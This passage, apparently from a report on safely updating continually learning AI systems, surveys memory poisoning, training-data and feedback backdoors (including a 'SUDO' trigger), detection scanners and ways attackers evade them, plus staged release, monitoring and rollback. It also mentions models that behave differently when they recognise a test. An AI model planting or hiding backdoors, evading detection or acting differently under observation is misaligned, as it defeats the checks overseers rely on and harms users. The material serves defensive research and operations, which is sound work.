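Attackers can also exploit persistent memory. *Zombie Agents* (2026) found that a single exposure to hostile content can influence later sessions, and that summarising or shortening the memory doesn't reliably remove it. In *MemoryGraft* (2025), false records of past successes continued to have an effect until someone cleaned or rebuilt the memory. *MemPoison* (2026) points out that checking each note as it arrives is not enough, because some attacks work only when several notes combine or a particular request comes up later. It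 also warns that very strict filters would block harmless but unusual memories.

These experiments show what can go wrong but not how common such failures are in deployed products, as *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) acknowledges. It recommends storing little by default and letting people review and withdraw what is stored. Deleting a note may not be enough if the system has already copied it or worked it into a summary, so an operator should record which later notes depend on each earlier one.

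An operator can also check memories when the assistant retrieves them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines a request and the retrieved notes before the model replies. It caught 97 percent of violations in one simulated office and 98 percent in the other, but judging from its reported scores, roughly half of its alarms were false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the assistant answer without its memory, but not if a person has to review each one.

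### Keeping a learning system close to the tested one

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several ways to make evaluations last longer, and describes none of them as fully developed.

| Proposal | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on distance from the tested version | A clear trigger for a new evaluation | An average can hide a narrow but dangerous change |
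| A log of what the system learned | Evidence for finding the cause of a fault | Doesn't show what effect the learning had |
| Safety components that never change | Protection against overwriting | Other parts can still change how the system behaves |
| Checks on internal mechanisms | Possible warning before behaviour changes | Reliable methods don't exist yet |

A distance limit requires a way to measure how far apart two versions of a system are. *RADE* (2026) proposes using the share of requests on which they choose a different type of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. *RADE* compares successive versions, but an operator who wants to limit total drift should compare the current version with the tested one. The measure misses changes within an answer, such as when an assistant still answers a question about refunds but now gives the wrong deadline.

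The operator can test the effect of stored memory more directly by running the same request with and without it. *DriftGuard* (2026) uses such paired runs. It records changes to the agent's next action separately from effects on security or the task, because many changed actions do no harm.

Logs are most useful after something has gone wrong. Wilf-Townsend imagines an insurance agent whose daily use gradually and unintentionally teaches a model to discriminate illegally. A software company has adapted the model for insurers, and the original developer knows most about how to test it. A log could help a court decide who was responsible, but it would contain clients' personal data, and someone would still have to notice the discrimination.

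Fixed safety components would require a new design, because the weights behind a model's refusals also serve other functions. Even then, refusals could weaken without any change to the weights. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, the coding agent's weights stayed the same, but it stopped refusing nearly half of the harmful requests because its memory changed the context in which it made each decision.

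The internal mechanisms behind refusal were presumably still intact in that agent, so evaluators would need to check whether they become active on real requests, as well as whether they exist. Checking a model's internals could still help. When researchers trained GPT-4o on bad advice, a warning sign appeared inside the model before their test questions detected any misbehaviour. If automated checks for such signs took little computing power, running them after every batch of learning might catch a decline that occasional tests would miss.

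Until such methods exist, an operator can follow the agencies' rule by separating learning from release. A copy of the system that serves no users would do the learning, and the operator would test that copy and release it as a frozen version, perhaps once a week. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes it as plausible that AI companies will keep their least restricted learning systems in-house and release tested snapshots. A user who corrects a mistake might see it again until the next release, unless the system also saves the correction in a memory that the user can read and delete.

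## What passing the tests leaves uncertain, and how release and rollback cover it

An operator that freezes a candidate before testing it knows what it is releasing, but a candidate that passes can still do harm. A pass supports only the belief that, on requests like those in the test, the candidate probably fails no more often than the calculated bound.

Suppose the refund company's test suite has no question about gift cards, and retraining has taught the model to tell customers, wrongly, that gift cards never expire. The candidate can answer all 1,000 questions correctly and still mislead customers who ask about expiry. Ten times as many questions on the same subjects would tighten the bound for those subjects but leave gift cards untested. OpenAI left a similar gap by not testing for sycophancy. Replaying recent conversations narrows the gap, because customers raise subjects that testers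 forget, but whoever marks the replies still has to recognise the fault.

A model that recognises a test may behave differently with real users, and monitoring after release may not catch this. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system appear to be weakening.

Test results are therefore only part of the argument for releasing a model. Other safety-critical industries set out the whole argument in a safety case, a structured document that backs each claim about risk with evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes safety cases for AI as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee, and they are not yet as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

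### Triggers that random tests miss

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a secret phrase. Suppose the trigger turns up by chance in one of every ten million ordinary requests. A test of 10,000 random requests would have a 0.1 percent chance of including it, and the operator would need about 30 million requests for a 95 percent chance. A careful attacker will pick a phrase that no honest customer types, so no sample of ordinary requests will contain it.

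Guessing the trigger is no easier. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, and an operator testing a million a second would need about four years to try them all. Letting the model write freely doesn't help much either. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 random outputs from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter was related to the backdoor.

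Ordinary test scores seldom reveal a backdoor. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, trained about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. On four standard tests, the models' average accuracy stayed within about 2.5 percent of that of models trained without the poison. One of the tests, TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, shifted by up to 10 percent for some backdoors. A broad test suite may therefore give a hint, but an operator can't tell whether poison or ordinary training caused such a shift. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) even describes a poisoned model for sorting security alerts whose scores looked much better than the untrained model's, although it failed completely on the alerts the attacker had chosen.

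Backdoors can also enter through feedback. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest rater who adds the word "SUDO" to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful reply as the better one. With half a percent of the ratings poisoned, the reward model scored the safer reply higher in only 44 percent of pairs containing the word, down from 75 percent. Its accuracy on prompts without the word held up even when 10 percent of the ratings were poisoned. Planting the backdoor in the chatbot itself required poisoning about 5 percent of the ratings, more than most outsiders could supply.

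### Searching the data

Operators can look for poisoned examples before training on them, but current filters do badly. One common filter flags text to which a small language model assigns low probability. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* let such a filter flag up to 5 percent of clean examples. In one test, the filter caught 2.8 percent of the poisoned examples, while random flagging would have caught 5 percent. It did worse because the poisoned text looked more ordinary than the clean text.

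*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones. Five of ten filter set-ups found none of the poisoned examples, and the best found 40 percent. A language model that judged each example for safety, privacy and relevance found about 4 percent.

Some poisoned training data may be impossible to recognise by reading it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to everyday questions. They deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or seemed to favour it, which left answers like "59°" to a question about converting 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit. Other models trained on the remaining answers still named the United Kingdom as their favourite. This happened even across developers, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 trained on answers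 written by Google's Gemma 3. None of the 11 defences tested reliably stopped the attack, including filtering by a model that knew exactly how it worked and having another model reword every answer.

The attack needs far more control over the data than an ordinary voter has. Most of the datasets were poisoned throughout, and success depended on the poisoned share of the data, whereas the trigger attacks by Souly and colleagues depended on the number of poisoned examples. The attack matters most to operators who train on replies that another model wrote. Questioning the finished models sometimes exposed it, though less often when a password controlled the behaviour.

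### Searching the model

Inspecting the trained model has given better results. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. The scanner first prompts the model with the special markers that normally frame a conversation, which can make a backdoored model reproduce fragments of its poisoned training data. It then ranks pieces of those fragments by how heavily the model's attention mechanism weights them and how predictable they make its output. Part of a trigger often works as well as the whole, which makes the search easier.

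*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned with backdoors that always produce the same output, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, since a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of all clean models would still clear all 13 about 5 percent of the time. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights. Microsoft says that the scanner works less well when the planted behaviour varies, as with insecure code, and that it needs access to the model's weights. A customer who uses a hosted model therefore can't run it.

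Hughes and colleagues tested candidate triggers one at a time. They added each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts, which takes 3.6 million replies per model, and ranked the tokens by how often the planted behaviour appeared. The true trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list, and a search for two-token phrases from the same list would have 576 million candidates. In some models, random tokens set off the bad behaviour so often that the trigger didn't stand out. Other backdoors had no trigger phrase and made the model speak badly of a named person whenever the conversation turned to him.

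An operator checking an update can compare the new model's weights with the current model's, an advantage over someone inspecting an unfamiliar model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that such a comparison can often rank part of a backdoor trigger first among 49,152 tokens, without running the suspect model.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) used the comparison to look for changes that the operator had not asked for. A script listed the tokens that an update's weight changes affected most, and a language model read the list along with a short brief on what the update should do. The planted backdoor made a small coding model send web requests to the wrong address. The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the brief said that the new address was intended, it flagged only 1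 of the 47.

Planted backdoors are presumably rare, so most flags would be false even at those good rates. Suppose one update in 1,000 has a backdoor. Among 100,000 updates, the method would flag 85 of the 100 backdoored ones and about 2,200 clean ones, so only one flag in 27 would be real. An update without a flag would still have about a one in 6,500 chance of containing a backdoor. The method is useful for deciding which updates need a closer look, but it can't show that an update is clean.

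It missed all 48 backdoored updates made with LoRA, which trains only added weights, and all 12 that changed a single character of the address. A simpler and more effective check ran the old and new models on six ordinary tasks and listed the tokens that the update had made more likely. With that list, the reviewing model flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored updates and 41 of the 48 made with LoRA. Bulut did not test either method against attackers who knew about it.

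Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested evasion on a model with 4 billion weights. Their best method, which reads the change in weights, put a word naming the planted behaviour among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, although an operator wouldn't know which word to look for. No method resisted both of the evasion techniques tested. An attacker could defeat the weight-reading method by shuffling the order of the model's internal units. Methods that compare outputs still worked after the shuffling, but failed when the attacker had penalised the model during training for departing from the original on ordinary prompts.

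Someone who only casts votes can do neither, because both require control of the training run. But the operator may apply the penalty itself. Anchoring, the remedy Usama and Qadir used against leakage, also keeps the candidate close to the current model on ordinary requests. Anchoring could therefore hide a voter's backdoor from a comparison of outputs, though it might also keep the backdoor from forming. When Hughes and colleagues trained with a similar penalty, triggers that switch off refusals worked about 9 percent of the time instead of 39 percent. But triggers for negative replies still worked about 68 percent of the time in the models that the penalty had not ruined. An operator who uses anchoring should therefore inspect the weights as well as the outputs.

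All these comparisons show only what has changed since the reference version. If a backdoor was introduced three updates ago, the current model has it too, so comparing the candidate with the current model won't reveal it.

### Why the data still needs protection

In their rule, the agencies ask operators to secure the data as well as re-test the model, and backdoors show why both are needed. An attacker who picks a rare trigger can get a backdoored model past every test an operator could realistically run, so better testing can't make up for careless handling of feedback.

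Filters miss most of the poisoned data in these experiments, so securing the data also requires measures that don't depend on recognising the poison, such as vote caps, quarantine and provenance records. Draganov and colleagues likewise recommend combining provenance records with audits of whole datasets and of the trained model.

Some tampered or faulty updates will still pass the tests. The harm they do depends on how many people use them before someone notices the problem and how quickly the operator can withdraw them.

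### Running the candidate unseen

In a shadow run, the candidate answers live requests alongside the current model, but users see only the current model's replies. This can reveal crashes, slow answers, broken formats and private details in replies, at no risk to customers. The refund company could run one for a week and have staff read the replies where the two models' decisions differed.

A shadow run can't show whether customers would understand the candidate model or act on its advice, because they don't see its replies. It also covers only one turn at a time, because the customer's next message responds to the current model's reply. If the candidate can issue refunds or send emails, the operator has to replace those tools with dummy versions, or customers will get two refunds. A backdoor also stays hidden unless someone uses its trigger during the run, and an attacker has good reason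 not to.

### What a 1 percent release can reveal

The next step is to give the candidate to a small, randomly chosen share of users. Suppose it causes some harm once in 10,000 sessions. The chance of seeing at least one case in n sessions is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ,

which reaches 95 percent at about 30,000 sessions. If each user has one session during the trial, the 1 percent group needs 30,000 users, and the product needs three million.

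That assumes the operator notices every case. If only one harmed user in ten reports the harm, the operator receives one report per 100,000 sessions, and the trial has to be ten times as large. The operator may also need to show that the candidate is worse than the current model, because some harms occur with both models.

| What the operator wants to see | Sessions in the 1% group | Users of the whole product, at one session each |
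|---|---|---|
| At least one case, if it notices every case | 30,000 | 3 million |
| At least one report, if one case in ten leads to a report | 300,000 | 30 million |
| A rise from one case in 20,000 sessions to one in 10,000 | 180,000 | 18 million |

The first two rows give a 95 percent chance of success, and the last gives about 80 percent. More sessions per user reduce the number of users needed, but not always in proportion. If the harm affects only people with a gambling problem, 30,000 sessions from 3,000 people may include very few of them.

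A product with 100 million sessions a day gets 30,000 sessions in its 1 percent group within 45 minutes. The refund company, with 10,000 chats a day, would need 300 days to get that many. It would do better to release the candidate to 10 percent of customers for a month, or to have staff read more of the replies. Collecting sessions quickly doesn't help with harm that users discover only weeks later, such as a missing booking.

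Frequent updates leave less time to observe each version. If a product has a million sessions a day and updates every five hours, its 1 percent group would collect about 2,100 sessions per version. That gives a 19 percent chance of seeing at least one case of the harm before the next version arrives.

A small release also limits the damage. If the harm occurs once in 10,000 sessions, an operator that stops after 30,000 sessions will have exposed about three people to it. A full release of the product with 100 million daily sessions would expose about 10,000 people a day.

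### Staged review at OpenAI

*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a related sequence that OpenAI uses for its most capable models. A model moves from research to employee use and then to public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. Before employees get a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and reviews alerts from employee use, and outside parties test the model and its protections against misuse. EconoTimes also reports that OpenAI held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

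Employees are a good first group for a release because the company can reach them quickly and they know how to report a fault. But they are a poor sample of the public. Few will ask a work tool for help with an addiction, so an employee release is better at revealing unsafe actions by an agent than bad advice to a vulnerable person.

### Stopping rules and monitoring

The operator should decide before the release which results will stop it. In the trial with 180,000 sessions, about 9 cases would be expected at the current model's rate and about 18 if the rate doubled. Stopping the release at 15 cases would give a false alarm about 4 percent of the time and catch a doubling about 79 percent of the time. A single confirmed leak of one customer's details to another should be enough to stop the release.

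A release rule written after the test results are in is easy to adjust to fit them. In April 2025, OpenAI's staff had good metrics but uneasy testers, and no rule about which should count for more. The rule should therefore also list gains that can't offset a harm, such as a rise in thumbs-up votes, and name someone who can stop the release without the agreement of the team that built the update.

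Once almost everyone has the new version, complaints are the quickest evidence of problems, but the raw count can mislead because it also rises when a product gains users or appears in the news. The operator should record which version each complaint concerns and keep a small random group on the old version for a few weeks. If the new version draws 30 complaints per 100,000 sessions and the old one draws 20 over the same days, news coverage is an unlikely explanation, provided both groups have enough sessions.

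Some harms, such as insecure code and flattery that users enjoy, produce few complaints. The operator has to look for them by reading a random sample of conversations, running automated searches for particular harms, and checking later outcomes such as callbacks. The operator can then turn each confirmed fault into a question in the regression suite. Similarly, when a model built for long tasks behaved unexpectedly, OpenAI paused its release to staff and turned the incidents into new tests.

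### Going back to an earlier version

A rollback is quick only if the operator has prepared for it. OpenAI needed about a day to withdraw the faulty GPT-4o. The operator has to keep the earlier weights together with their system prompt, settings and document index, because nobody has tested the old weights with a new prompt. It should also practise switching back. The earlier version may have faults, such as a privacy leak that the withdrawn update had fixed, so the operator may need a temporary filter until it can release a new fix.

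Storage rarely prevents rollback. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so even 1,750 versions a year would fit in 245 terabytes. Choosing which version to restore is harder, because the previous one is a safe choice only if the fault began with the current one. An operator who knows a backdoor's trigger can find the first bad version among 20 in about five tests by trying the trigger on stored versions and halving the range each time.

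### Cleaning up after a rollback

Restoring old weights removes the faulty model from use, but the data that made it faulty is still in storage. If the next training run uses that data, the fault can return. The operator may also have saved the faulty model's replies for later training.

Suppose an attacker's votes enter the refund company's data in week 12. The company discovers them in week 14 and restores version 11.

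| Item | How the company made it | Can the company use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Version 11 | Trained it before the attack | Yes |
| Version 12 | Trained version 11 further on votes that included the attacker's | No |
| Reward model | Trained it on the same votes | No |
| Version 13 | Trained version 12 further on honest votes | No, because it started from poisoned weights |
| Week 13's chat logs | Saved the replies that version 12 wrote to customers | Only after investigation |
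| Version 14 | Trained version 11 further on week 13's logs | Only after investigation |

Version 14 is the easiest to overlook, because its starting weights were clean and the customers in its logs were honest. The logs may be harmless if nobody used the trigger that week. But Draganov and colleagues showed that a preference can pass between models through answers that never mention it, so reading the logs isn't enough to establish that they're harmless. The effect depended on the share of such answers, so a few among mostly clean data pose less risk.

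To sort these items, the company needs records that link each version to its starting weights, its training data and any model that wrote or scored that data. It can then trace everything derived from the attacker's votes. Without the records, it would have to discard everything made since week 12, assuming it could date the attack.

The safer course is to return to version 11, exclude the attacker's accounts, retrain the reward model and the chatbot on the honest votes, and test the result with the known trigger as well as the usual suite. Training the faulty version further on good data would be cheaper, but it may not remove the planted behaviour. Honest data weakened such behaviour in several of the poisoning experiments, but Microsoft notes that a range of safety training methods failed to remove backdoors in research by Anthropic. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise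 in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a more targeted method that improved removal in the models tested but did not guarantee that nothing remained.

The company can roll back only the models it controls. If business customers trained their own models on version 12's replies, a rollback leaves those models unchanged, so the company has to tell the customers which dates and versions were affected.
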